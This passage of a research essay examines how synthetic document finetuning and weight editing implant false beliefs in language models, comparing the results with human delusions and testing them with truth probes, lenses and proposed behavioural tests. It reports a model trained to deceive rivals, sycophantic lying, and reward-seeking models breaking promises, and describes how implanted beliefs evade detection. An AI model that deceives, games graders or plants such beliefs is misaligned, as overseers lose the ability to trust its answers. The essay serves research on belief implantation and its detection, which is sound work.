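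The wording of the request may explain part of this. The model is told that the text contains something false, so it only needs to pick the least likely statement, which it could do even if it would otherwise have accepted that statement. A simple control would be to give the same model a text with the correct inverse square law and tell it that something in the text is false. If the model then objected to the inverse square law, its criticism of the inverse cube law would be weak evidence that it had retained the correct law.

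Another explanation is that the model is playing along when it solves the physics problems. Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that the false claims were true. It gave the false answers to direct questions but did badly once it also had to scrutinise its own reasoning. The gravity model behaves much the same way. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model also gave far fewer false answers than the SDF models when a false answer would have caused real harm. Slocum and colleagues do not report such a gap for egregious claims, as we would expect if SDF models hold those claims in something like the way a pretending model does.

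*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that role-play and sensitivity to context remain possible explanations for any belief implanted by SDF. It argues that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mainly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. If so, the gravity model is inconsistent because an enormous amount of ordinary text states the inverse square law. Stating a claim too openly may even lead the model to reject it. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a system prompt that also argued for the implanted claim, belief in the egregious claims fell significantly.

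Arguing with the gravity model does not permanently correct it, because a conversation leaves the weights unchanged. The model will presumably use the inverse cube law again in the next conversation. Some patients likewise return to a delusion once people stop arguing with them, which two-factor theorists attribute to the persisting first factor. The model's relapse needs no special explanation, because a language model loses every correction, right or wrong, when the conversation ends.

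### Does the edit supply a first factor?

Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger discuss the two-factor theory. Applying it to their models is an inference from their results, and the worked figures and proposed tests from here on are not theirs.

In Capgras delusion, the first factor is a missing response to a familiar face, which only suggests the idea of an impostor without anyone stating it. SDF instead trains the model to predict tens of thousands of documents that state the conclusion outright, so there is no puzzling experience for the belief to explain. Direct weight editing is even further from the theory, because it calculates the weight change that will produce the desired answer. Both methods insert the belief directly, skipping the step that the first factor is meant to explain, which is how the idea arises.

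A closer imitation would give the model abnormal data from which it had to infer the falsehood. Researchers could train it on recipes with short baking times, complaints about scorched paper and orders for heat-resistant tins, none of which mentioned an oven temperature. If the model's answers began to give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, it would have reached the falsehood through something like the inference that theorists attribute to patients.

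The edit does resemble a first factor in one way, in that it never goes away. The missing response recurs each time the man sees his wife, and the small matrices that SDF adds to the model take part in everything it computes. Removing them makes the model answer 350°F again. But this would also undo any harm the training had done to the model's judgement, so it cannot show which factor kept the falsehood in place. AR's case is ambiguous in the same way, because the ice water that briefly ended her delusion could have acted on either factor.

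### Is there a check that could fail?

Coltheart and Davies define the second factor as a failure to reject a hypothesis despite evidence against it. For an edited model to have this fault, the unedited model must have some ability to reject false claims, and it evidently does. The original Llama 3.3 70B rated the synthetic documents on most of the implanted claims as highly artificial, and the original Qwen3-8B almost never endorsed a false claim in its prompt through two rounds of push-back.

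During training, models don't seem to use their ability to recognise untrustworthy documents. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. When asked, models easily recognised that these documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training on documents without notices. The notices weakened only the egregious claims. Teaching a model about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of an article on the method, made no difference.

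Other experiments have also found that models can disregard warnings that a claim is false. An Ars Technica article, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes one that used six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. Models trained on documents that denied the claims still came to believe them. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the average belief rate only to 39.9 per cent. Models may not disregard every kind of warning. In informal experiments, the forum user gabeorosan found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect, but naming a well-known fiction author as its source, or having a credible expert deny it, significantly reduced belief.

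Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The model may not evaluate documents at all while it trains on them, or it may identify them as false and learn their content anyway. On either explanation, the model has no opportunity to reject a claim, because training changes the weights to make the document more predictable whether or not the model rates it as false.

The model can evaluate the claim later, when someone asks about it, but by then the training has changed the knowledge that it would compare the claim with. A model could therefore be good at rejecting falsehoods and still accept the one that SDF implanted, just as a careful bank clerk will accept a forged signature if the specimen on file is also forged. Xu and colleagues mention work on reinforcement learning in which one component proposes targets, another evaluates them, and a mismatch between the two resembles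 a delusion. A language model, however, has no separate evaluator that an edit could leave unchanged.

People can sometimes correct a false belief by remembering where they got it. A language model probably cannot do this for what it learned in training, and it has trouble even within a conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six models read some word pairs and complete others themselves. When asked straight away, the models always recognised the words they had supplied. When asked after a whole block of pairs, with no feedback, they correctly attributed 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own. None of these models had an implanted falsehood, so poor memory for sources is a weakness that models have even without editing.

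### Would a broken check let in other absurd claims?

If SDF damaged a model's ability to reject falsehoods, the damage should affect other subjects too. Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence on this, using a method that translates a model's activations into words. They counted how many of the ten most likely words were terms such as "false" or "wrong". The count averaged 0.534 when the original model processed a false claim. In SDF models, it averaged 0.324 for claims implanted in other models and 0.006 for their own implanted claims. The SDF models therefore still represented most falsehoods as false, though somewhat less strongly, but did not do so for the one they had learned.

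SDF models become more willing to believe that unfamiliar names belong to real things, which could mean that their check on belief is weaker. Nutter and colleagues largely avoided this side effect when they implanted false claims by grafting, so a model can believe a falsehood without becoming generally credulous. Nobody has yet challenged the grafted models in debate. If their claims survive it as well as those of ordinary SDF models, general credulity cannot be what makes the claims persist.

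A two-factor theorist could reply that patients do not believe every absurd idea either, because their ability to evaluate beliefs is only weakened. That is fair, so the 0.324 figure does not rule out a mild second factor. A better test would put the same new falsehood, on an unrelated subject, into the prompts of edited and unedited models and then present evidence against it. If the edited models were slower to give it up, they would have a general weakness of the kind the theory requires.

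Direct weight editing is more likely to cause such a weakness. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that methods of this kind consistently damaged models' core abilities. They explain this by the way a model's activations vary, which is a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They compare the change that an edit makes in each direction with the usual variation there:

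relative change = size of the change / usual variation in that direction

A change that would be trivial in one direction can overwhelm the normal signal in another, and Ren and colleagues report that a single edit often overwhelms the signal in many directions at once. Weight editing could therefore implant a falsehood and impair the model's reasoning in one operation, which comes as close as any of these methods to supplying both factors. Yet the falsehoods it implants fare worst under challenge, so damage to reasoning evidently isn't enough to make a falsehood persist.

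### Does resistance to absurd claims show a working check?

SDF implants egregious claims less firmly than plausible ones, and models are better at recognizing the egregious ones as false. This might be because the model evaluates the claims and rejects those it finds implausible. If so, that would count against McKay's version of the second factor in particular, since he holds that patients give too little weight to how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand.

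But a memory that couldn't evaluate anything would show a similar pattern. Suppose training has to raise the probability of a false answer to 0.9. An answer that starts at 0.2 has to rise by 3.6 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), while an absurd one that starts at one in a million has to rise by 16. If each document adds about the same amount, the absurd answer needs more than four times as many documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the original model's probability for the false answer predicts how well SDF works, as we would expect from this simple account.

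The notices about false documents seem to be better evidence of a check, because they weakened egregious claims and left the others alone. But a simple memory with no check could produce the same result. If 40,000 documents are far more than a plausible claim needs, a notice could make every document less effective without visibly weakening that claim, while the same loss would show in a claim that was only barely implanted. If the experiment were repeated with far fewer documents and the notices then weakened plausible claims as well, they would be acting on all claims alike.

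The gravity model is more persuasive evidence. It can identify the false law when asked to criticise it, so it must be able to detect the error, even if the request prompts it to check. That ability is therefore not broken, though something keeps the model from using it in a physics problem.

### What does the evidence warrant?

Persistence is a sign of a fault only if the evidence favours giving the belief up. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and for an edited model the obvious evidence to include is the training documents. Whether the evidence favours giving the belief up depends on whether those documents count as independent pieces of evidence.

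Suppose they do, and that each is 1 per cent more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Then 40,000 documents multiply the odds by 1.01 to the power of 40,000, which is more than 10 to the power of 172. Even a claim that started at one in a million would become practically certain, and no debate could change that. But a single language model wrote all the documents from the same universe context, so they are more like one piece of evidence repeated many times. Suppose instead that the whole collection is 1,000 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The table applies that figure to two claims, then shows the effect on each of either four arguments that each favour the truth by 2 to 1 or one detailed web page that favours it by 100 to 1.

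| Claim | Prior probability | After the documents | Then after four arguments | Or after one web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Absurd | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |

These numbers are invented, but much of the pattern matches the experiments. The plausible claim survives a debate but gives way to a detailed account of the truth, while the absurd claim has little support to begin with. On this view, a model that defends the Kansas story for four turns is doing roughly what its evidence warrants. Its response to the warning is also defensible, because the warning does not name the false claim. Someone told that one of the many things they learned at school was false has little reason to give up any particular one. Being asked about Kansas straight afterwards is only a weak hint.

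The calculation is also wrong about the absurd claim, which it gives a probability of 0.001, although SDF models often assert egregious claims when asked directly. It implies that a document labelled as a deliberate deception should provide no support, yet labelled documents implanted plausible claims almost as well as ordinary ones. Reading a page twenty times provides no more evidence than reading it once, but Slocum and colleagues could replace many of the documents on plausible claims with repeats of the rest without weakening belief. For one egregious claim, that reviewers skip code after an "ignore below" comment, cutting 40,000 different documents to 2,000 and repeating them did lower belief, from 80 to 50 per cent. The irrational step is therefore training, which changes the weights without regard to how much evidence the documents provide. Once the claim is implanted, the model responds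 to argument and evidence fairly sensibly.

### Can the comparison be saved?

A defender of the two-factor theory could argue that every language model, edited or not, has the second factor. Slocum and colleagues suspect that models do not learn to criticise their firmest beliefs, which supports this view. Models would then check claims in their prompts well but claims in their weights poorly. An edit would supply the false content, and the poor check would let it stay. This would explain why longer reasoning does so little and why models invent stories to protect a claim. The gravity model is also compatible with this view, since two-factor theorists allow that a weakened ability can work when something strengthens it.

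The proposal also avoids McKay's objection that patients who cannot revise their beliefs could not have adopted a delusion in the first place. A language model adopts a claim in training, when its weights change, and is challenged on it in conversation, when its weights are fixed. Training can therefore implant a claim very easily even if the claim is hard to dislodge in conversation.

But a second factor is supposed to separate people with delusions from people without them. If every model has the same weak check, that check cannot be what makes an edited model abnormal. An unaltered model would presumably also keep giving 350°F through four turns of debate, and that would not be a fault. The relevant test is whether edited models hold falsehoods more firmly than ordinary models hold truths. Of these challenges, only the web-search experiment compares the two, and it found that false and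 true beliefs gave way to about the same extent.

Maher's one-factor theory, on which delusions come from ordinary reasoning about abnormal data, therefore fits most SDF models better. The documents are abnormal, and the model handles them like any other text. The comparison is imperfect because Maher's patients reason their way to an explanation, while a model in training does not. But the theory explains the plausible claims without assuming a faulty check. The egregious claims don't require a faulty check either, because models can often reject them when asked to look for an error. This leaves unexplained why a model that can recognise that a law of gravity is false keeps using it until it is asked to check.

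## Does the model represent the falsehood as it represents what it knows?

A model that solves physics problems with an inverse cube law may represent that law as it represents the boiling point of water, or training may only have taught it which answers to give while its activations still represent the law as false. The model would write the same solutions in either case. Training can also make a behavioural test less informative. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for never naming the prompt as its source, so the fact that it doesn't name the prompt is now poor evidence of what it believes.

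Psychologists studying Capgras delusion had a similar problem, and skin conductance gave them a measure that did not depend on what patients said. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, but interpreting them is hard.

### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers need statements they know to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues made 200 from DBpedia14, a public dataset that sorts real things into 14 categories. Each statement describes something, such as the Colombian airline Líneas Aéreas La Urraca, offers two categories and gives one as the answer. The statement is true if that category is right.

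The researchers ran the edited Llama 3.3 70B on each statement and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 35, a list *a* of 8,192 numbers. A program then searched for a list of weights *w* and a number *b* that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀa + b))

close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This is logistic regression. The activations for which wᵀa + b = 0 form a flat boundary, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other.

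With 8,192 numbers per statement and only 200 statements, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. A probe therefore has to work on statements it was not built from, and this one also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

The probe could still be responding to wording, although tests of similar probes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) count against this. On Spanish translations of statements comparing numbers, a classifier given only the words was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while probes that read activations were right 97 per cent of the time. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, in some early layers, probes trained on simple positive statements mistake true for false and false for true in almost all negated statements. This fault disappears in the middle layers.

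In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn to separate true from false statements because this helps them predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Their small artificial model memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false only later. Documents written for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) surround the false claim with supporting detail and never correct it. If the explanation carries over to large models, we should expect those trained on such documents to represent the claim as they represent true statements.

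### When the probe gets it wrong

For each implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues turned two-option questions into pairs of statements, one true and one false. They counted a pair only if the probe got both wrong, for instance by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false. A probe that guessed at random would get both wrong in about a quarter of the pairs.

The probe made this double mistake at a high rate for most claims implanted by prompting or SDF, but not for the most egregious ones. By this measure, the edited model represents the new answer like a truth and the old answer like a falsehood. The result was weaker when the statements were written as short chats, but the probe also misclassified many of those chats in the unaltered model, so it may be less accurate on chats.

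Direct weight editing seems to leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that selects some of the weights changed by the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. The mask reversed 80 per cent of the edits it was trained on and more than 70 per cent of other edits. One mask cannot contain the original answer for every edit, so those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. The researchers conclude that these edits suppress knowledge without overwriting it, and that this is why related facts fail to change.

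The good result for prompting is a reason to interpret the probe carefully, because many prompted models drop the claim as soon as someone warns them or argues with them. A prompt may make the model treat a claim as true until someone challenges it, or the probe may be measuring something other than truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how that could happen. In its experiment, the prompt gave a model a flag set to 0 or 1, and the model had learned to report the flag truthfully to allies and give rivals the opposite answer. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the flag from the model's activations in conversations with allies, then applied it to conversations with rivals. The score was the chance that the probe ranked a randomly chosen 1 above a randomly chosen 0, so 0.5 is guessing. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that always deceived rivals, the probe scored 0.006, which is almost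 perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the true value.

In conversations with allies, the true value is always the same as the answer the task calls for. A probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one, and we cannot tell which from its training data.

The DBpedia14 probe has the same ambiguity if, as seems likely, the model usually answers such questions correctly. In nearly all the training statements, whether a statement is true then coincides with whether it matches the answer the model would give, so the probe could be tracking either. The two differ for a model that has learned to say 450°F but still represents the figure as false, which is the case the probe is meant to detect. Slocum and colleagues also applied the probe with a system prompt warning the model about its false training.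 The readings fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims, as the models' answers had, but both interpretations of the probe would predict that result.

One remedy is to include difficult cases when training the probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these at once did well on each.

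### A probe trained on implanted claims

In a similar second test, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They looked for one direction in the activations of layer 15 that separates true statements from false ones across all 60 subjects. They call this adversarial probing because the test is designed to expose the implants.

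The true implants keep the probe from learning to label as false anything that came from synthetic documents or that the model learned recently. (Slocum and colleagues cite work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others showing that activations encode roughly when in training a model learned something.) The researchers used the facts that were not implanted to check that the probe still recognises ordinary knowledge. To test each subject, they trained a probe on the other 59 and applied it to the one left out.

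The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims but still classified the rest, and all the after-cutoff claims, as true. So SDF leaves signs of synthetic training in the activations, but even a probe that can use these signs misses the most plausible claims.

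The result for after-cutoff claims is the least surprising. Nothing in the model's training data contradicts those claims, so the model has little basis for marking them as false. The result for before-cutoff claims is more impressive, because the training data included reports of the real events.

The test shows that a flat boundary learned from 59 other subjects does not separate the claims that escaped from genuine knowledge. A flat boundary fitted to the tested subject might separate them, so Slocum and colleagues go a little too far in calling these claims linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which would mean that no flat boundary works. A curved boundary might also succeed. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), researchers are still studying whether a model encodes correctness along a single direction or in a more complicated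 way.

### What gave the other claims away?

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently from known truths without disbelieving it. They compared an adversarial probe's direction with the directions of features found by a sparse autoencoder to learn what the probe was using. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features, most of which people can interpret. They examined the 20 features that matched the probe most strongly.

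Some of the features that influenced the probe were ones we would hope to find. Features that respond to conspiracy theories and to false statements about geography pushed it towards "false". So did a feature that responds to impossible or hypothetical situations, such as lifting an elephant with a helium balloon. Features that respond to what is normal, typical or cautious pushed it towards "true".

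The last group probably reflects the way the documents were written. Synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, since a language model presenting a strange claim as fact tends to call it unexpected. A model trained on them may associate the claim with surprise, and the probe may detect that surprise rather than falsehood. Since true claims can also be surprising, researchers could check this by implanting 20 true claims that are as surprising as the false ones, and describing both in equally flat language. If the probe still identified the false claims, surprise would not be the reason.

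The feature for hypotheticals recalls Gregory Currie's proposal that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. An edited model might represent the cake claim partly as a "what if" and still assert it. But the feature was only the fourteenth strongest match, and the researchers picked the categories by hand, so this is only a tentative lead.

### Unspoken doubts

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later on. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

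A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed one for the path from a given layer to the last layer and averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts. For activations *h* in that layer, the lens gives

scores = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where *J* is the averaged table, "norm" rescales the result, *U* is the model's own matrix for turning final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves what the activation generally disposes the model to say. The words need not appear in the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which it never wrote.

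Sutradhar and Roger fitted a lens to Qwen3-8B and counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in layers 16 to 28 just after the model has read a claim in its tag, before it answers.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
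| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, and implanted in this model | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, but implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

An SDF model represents its implanted false claim much as the original model represents a true one, and the prompt-conditioned model does the same for whatever appears in the tag. Readings taken while the models wrote their answers showed a similar pattern, including for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

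A low count could mean that finetuning had changed the activations so much that the lens no longer fitted them. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results stayed the same. They also put a separate set of false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model averaged 1.46 falsity words with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 without the tag and almost none with it, so training had reduced the signs of falsehood throughout the system prompt, not only inside the tag. This test is harder to interpret, because a model that had merely learned never to call the contents of a tag false might give the same readings.

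This is a weakness of the lens as a check on behaviour. The lens measures what the activations incline a model to say, and the training documents never expressed doubt about their claims, so we expect training on them to make the word "false" less likely whether or not the model believed the claims. Comparing individual claims gives mixed support. In the model with reinforcement learning, claims with higher falsity counts survived push-back less often (rank correlation −0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but there was no clear relationship before reinforcement learning.

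The score also depends on which words are on the list. In Gurnee and colleagues' work, the lens showed "fictional" when a model played a character. Sutradhar and Roger's English list contains neither "fictional" nor "hypothetical", so a model that treated the claim as part of a story could score close to zero. Adding those words would be an easy way to follow up the hint from the adversarial probe, but it would not settle the question, because the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and cannot show most of a model's features.

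### Traces on unrelated text

Slocum and colleagues found in Qwen3-1.7B that an implanted claim also leaves traces in the model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 narrowly finetuned models, 20 of them made with SDF. They used much the same method, but on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary passages.

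They gave the results to an AI agent that knew nothing about the training. After at most five exchanges with the models, it identified the broad subject or purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges. The content of direct weight edits can also be recovered. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the new answer from the changed weights alone with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

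Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias toward cakes can help a model predict them. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. The finetuned models then predicted their training documents worse. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace had been interfering.

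Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removes the traces. One ordinary passage for every ten synthetic documents made a large difference, and with equal numbers the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also weakened belief in the false claims, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Slocum and colleagues normally use equal numbers, but they left out the ordinary text when they implanted 40 claims at once for the adversarial probes. Those probes may therefore have had more traces to detect than they would in a model trained the usual way. The true implants had the same training, however, which limits how much this could have helped.

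### Stored apart, used everywhere

Suppose that a probe can always distinguish the cake claim from what the model learned in its original training. It would be tempting to conclude that the claim is isolated, but a simple calculation shows why this does not follow. Write the activations for the claim as *t* + *m*, where *t* is what the claim shares with known truths and *m* is a marker found only on implanted claims. Suppose that a later step in the model's computation responds to activations along some direction *r*. It receives

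rᵀ(t + m) = rᵀt + rᵀm

If rᵀm is zero for every direction *r* that later steps use, the marker *m* has no effect on those steps. A probe along *m* will identify the claim every time, but the model will still use 450°F in every recipe and fuel estimate. Similarly, a person may remember exactly which teacher taught them a fact and still rely on it as much as any other.

SDF models already store the claim separately, in small added matrices, yet they still use it widely. A claim can also look just like a known truth to a probe without the model drawing any further conclusions from it, because the probe reads one statement at a time and doesn't measure what the model does with it afterwards, which is what isolation depends on.

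A marker would matter if the model used it to limit the claim's influence. Stone and Young's account of delusions seems to need such a marker, since a person who avoids drawing out a belief's consequences must keep track of which belief it is. Egregious claims are the most likely to carry one because they resemble truths least on the standard probe, but that could also be because they were weakly implanted.

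Researchers could test this by changing the marker directly. They could subtract *m* from the activations while an edited model estimates a bakery's fuel bill, and compare the effect with that of subtracting random directions of the same size. If only subtracting *m* moved the estimate towards the bill implied by 450°F, the marker had been keeping the claim out of the calculation. They could also add *m* to the activations for a fact the model learned in its original training, such as the boiling point of water, and see whether the model stopped using that fact.

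## Which behavioural tests would tell an isolated belief from an integrated one?

An edited model answers 450°F whether its belief is isolated or integrated, so a useful test needs a question whose answer depends on which it is. The table lists seven such tests. Those marked as proposals go beyond the published experiments on edited models described so far.

| Test | Result if the belief is isolated | Result if it is integrated | Tried on implanted claims? |
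|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences absent from the training documents | Answers stay as they were | Answers shift as the claim implies | Partly |
| Consequences that need a second fact | The model states both facts but does not combine them | The model combines them | For weight edits; the version below is a proposal |
| Unprompted use in a task | The model works from the truth | The model works from the claim | Yes |
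| New evidence | At most a direct correction changes the answer | Indirect evidence changes it too | Direct evidence only; the rest is a proposal |
| Constancy | The claim appears in some settings only | The claim appears in all of them | Languages and formats; roles are a proposal |
| Contradiction | The model lets both statements stand | The model notices and responds | Yes; sorting the responses is a proposal |
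| Withdrawal of the claim | Apparent consequences remain | Consequences go too | Proposal |

### Consequences the documents never state

An edited model that expects ovens to wear out sooner may have inferred this from the implanted claim or read it in training. To rule out the latter, researchers could list the claim's consequences before generating any documents, hold out half of them, and delete every document that states a held-out consequence. After training, they would ask the edited and unaltered models about the held-out consequences. Huang and colleagues suggested a similar precaution for weight edits.

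Questions with numerical answers work best, such as how long a cake bakery's ovens take to warm up in the morning, because numbers can reveal small shifts and need no interpretation. The two models should give about the same time if the claim is isolated, while the edited model should give a longer time if it is integrated.

The wording of a question can reveal the claim it tests. Sutradhar and Roger put a false claim about the film stock used for *The Godfather* in the prompt, then asked for a quiz question about which film stock gave the film its sepia tone. That question already contains half the claim. A simple check is to show the questions to someone who has not seen the claim and ask them to guess the claim.

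If an edited model's answers to questions about the implanted claim's consequences don't change, the questions may be too hard. Researchers can check this by putting the claim in the unedited model's prompt and asking the same questions. If that model can't work out the consequences either, the edited model's failure isn't evidence that the belief is isolated.

### Consequences that need a second fact

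*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) takes several criteria for belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. One is that beliefs should combine with other beliefs and with motives. This suggests testing whether the model can combine the cake claim with a fact that documents about cakes are unlikely to mention.

Pure tin melts at just under 450°F. Researchers could ask a model whether a small tin ornament can stay in the oven while a sponge cake bakes. An ordinary model should say yes, because the cake bakes at 350°F, well below tin's melting point. An edited model that combines its false baking temperature with tin's melting point should warn that the ornament may melt. The researchers would also ask for tin's melting point separately, to check that the model knows it.

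Suppose the model gives 450°F for cakes and the right melting point for tin, but calls the ornament safe. The tester then puts both figures in one conversation and asks again. If the model now changes its answer, it had only failed to combine them, as David Lewis had with his beliefs about the streets of Princeton. If it still calls the ornament safe, the 450°F claim looks much more like a circumscribed delusion.

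An edited model might warn that tin will melt only because training on hot ovens has made it predict that everything melts. Questions about two other metals would test for this. Lead melts at 621°F and should stay solid at either baking temperature, while indium melts at 314°F and should melt at both, so the edit should change only the answer about tin.

The RippleEdits question about the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband requires a model to combine an edited fact with other facts, and models with edited weights often failed this kind of test. The Fermi estimates that Slocum and colleagues used also draw on other facts, but the training documents may have supplied some of those facts.

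### Unprompted use in a task

In this test, the model gets a task that will fail if it uses the wrong temperature, but the instructions never mention temperature. An example is writing the control program for a bakery's ovens. SDF models have usually used their implanted claims in such tasks, except for egregious ones. Researchers should score only the first version of the program, because if the model can run it in a realistic simulator, it will learn the true temperature from the results.

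A model may also fail to use a claim because of how it was trained. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what they think their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. In early experiments, SDF reliably implanted beliefs about the grader, judged by direct questions, but these beliefs often failed to surface in practical tasks. The researchers then left out the masked marker and the ordinary web text, which normally keep a model from bringing up an implanted subject where it is irrelevant, but in some settings the models still seldom recalled the belief. Training one model with these measures and one without them would show whether the measures stop the model from using the cake claim in the oven program.

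The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect to the claim when it comes from training on so much text about the subject. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by training two copies of a model on matching documents that make opposite claims, then comparing the copies. In one experiment, they used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. One copy was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other on documents saying that it rewards honesty. With a late version, the first copy broke an explicit promise in 87 per cent of runs and the second in 9 per cent.

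With an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, both well below the rate before training on the documents. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made the model more honest because they discussed honesty so much. Comparing the two copies with each other largely removes this effect, which a comparison with the untrained model would have mixed with the effect of the belief.

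For cakes, one copy could be trained on documents that give the right baking temperature as 450°F, and the other on documents that give it as 250°F. If the first copy then writes hotter oven programs than the second, the difference cannot come merely from training on text about cakes. The documents should describe cakes and ovens without showing AI models programming ovens, because a model could imitate those programs without believing the claim. Højmark and colleagues took the same precaution with their documents about graders.

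### New evidence

Evidence against the claim that cakes bake at 450°F can be more or less direct. A user might tell the model that cakes bake at 350°F, show it a bakery's oven records, or mention that the coating on most cake tins breaks down above 400°F. The last is not about baking temperatures, but it makes 450°F implausible. If the belief is integrated, all three should make the model less sure of it, and evidence in favour should make the model surer. If the belief is insulated from evidence, none of the three will have much effect. A model that had only learned a phrase by rote would abandon it only when told that cakes bake at 350°F.

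To test whether a model believes a falsehood, we should compare how firmly it defends the falsehood with how firmly it defends the truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on conversations in the voice of historical figures such as Darwin. They then had the model assert a claim and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by false claims that the figure would have accepted in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for other false claims on similar topics and 65 per cent for claims that were accepted then and are still true.

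Models with emergent misalignment showed the reverse pattern. A Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training defended a set of mostly harmful falsehoods 56 per cent of the time, but true statements only 35 per cent of the time. Such a model holds its falsehoods firmly, but differently from its ordinary knowledge.

### Constancy across languages, formats and roles

If a belief is constant, changing the form of the question should not change the answer. Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. SDF models gave the false answers as often as in English, although their training documents were all in English. Padding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either.

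Prompted models also passed the language test, and many of them drop their claims as soon as someone challenges them. Passing is therefore weak evidence of an integrated belief. Failing would be more informative, since a model that asserts a claim only in English has probably learned only its wording.

Tests that assign the model a role need more care, because some roles should change the answer. A model playing Darwin should deny knowing about DNA. But a caterer, an oven engineer and a food-safety inspector have no reason to disagree about the temperature for baking a cake. A model that gives 450°F as an assistant and 350°F as an oven engineer would be showing something like double bookkeeping.

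That result, too, has another possible explanation. The role may make the model draw on text by real oven engineers, which gives the temperature as 350°F. To test this, researchers could teach the model a surprising true fact in the same way and ask about it in the same roles. They should also check separately that the model is still playing the role, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that models often retracted a claim while staying in character.

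### Explaining a contradiction away or ignoring it

Sutradhar and Roger used two kinds of question that conflict with a claim. In the first, the user describes the conflict and asks the model to resolve it. In the second, the user assumes the truth while asking about something else. For example, to test the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the user mentions that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asks which ferries have the best view of the skyline.

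The ferry question is the better test of isolation because it doesn't point out the conflict. A model with an isolated claim would recommend ferries, while one with an integrated claim should object. A model might also fail to object out of politeness, so researchers need to measure how often it corrects users who make similar mistakes about ordinary facts.

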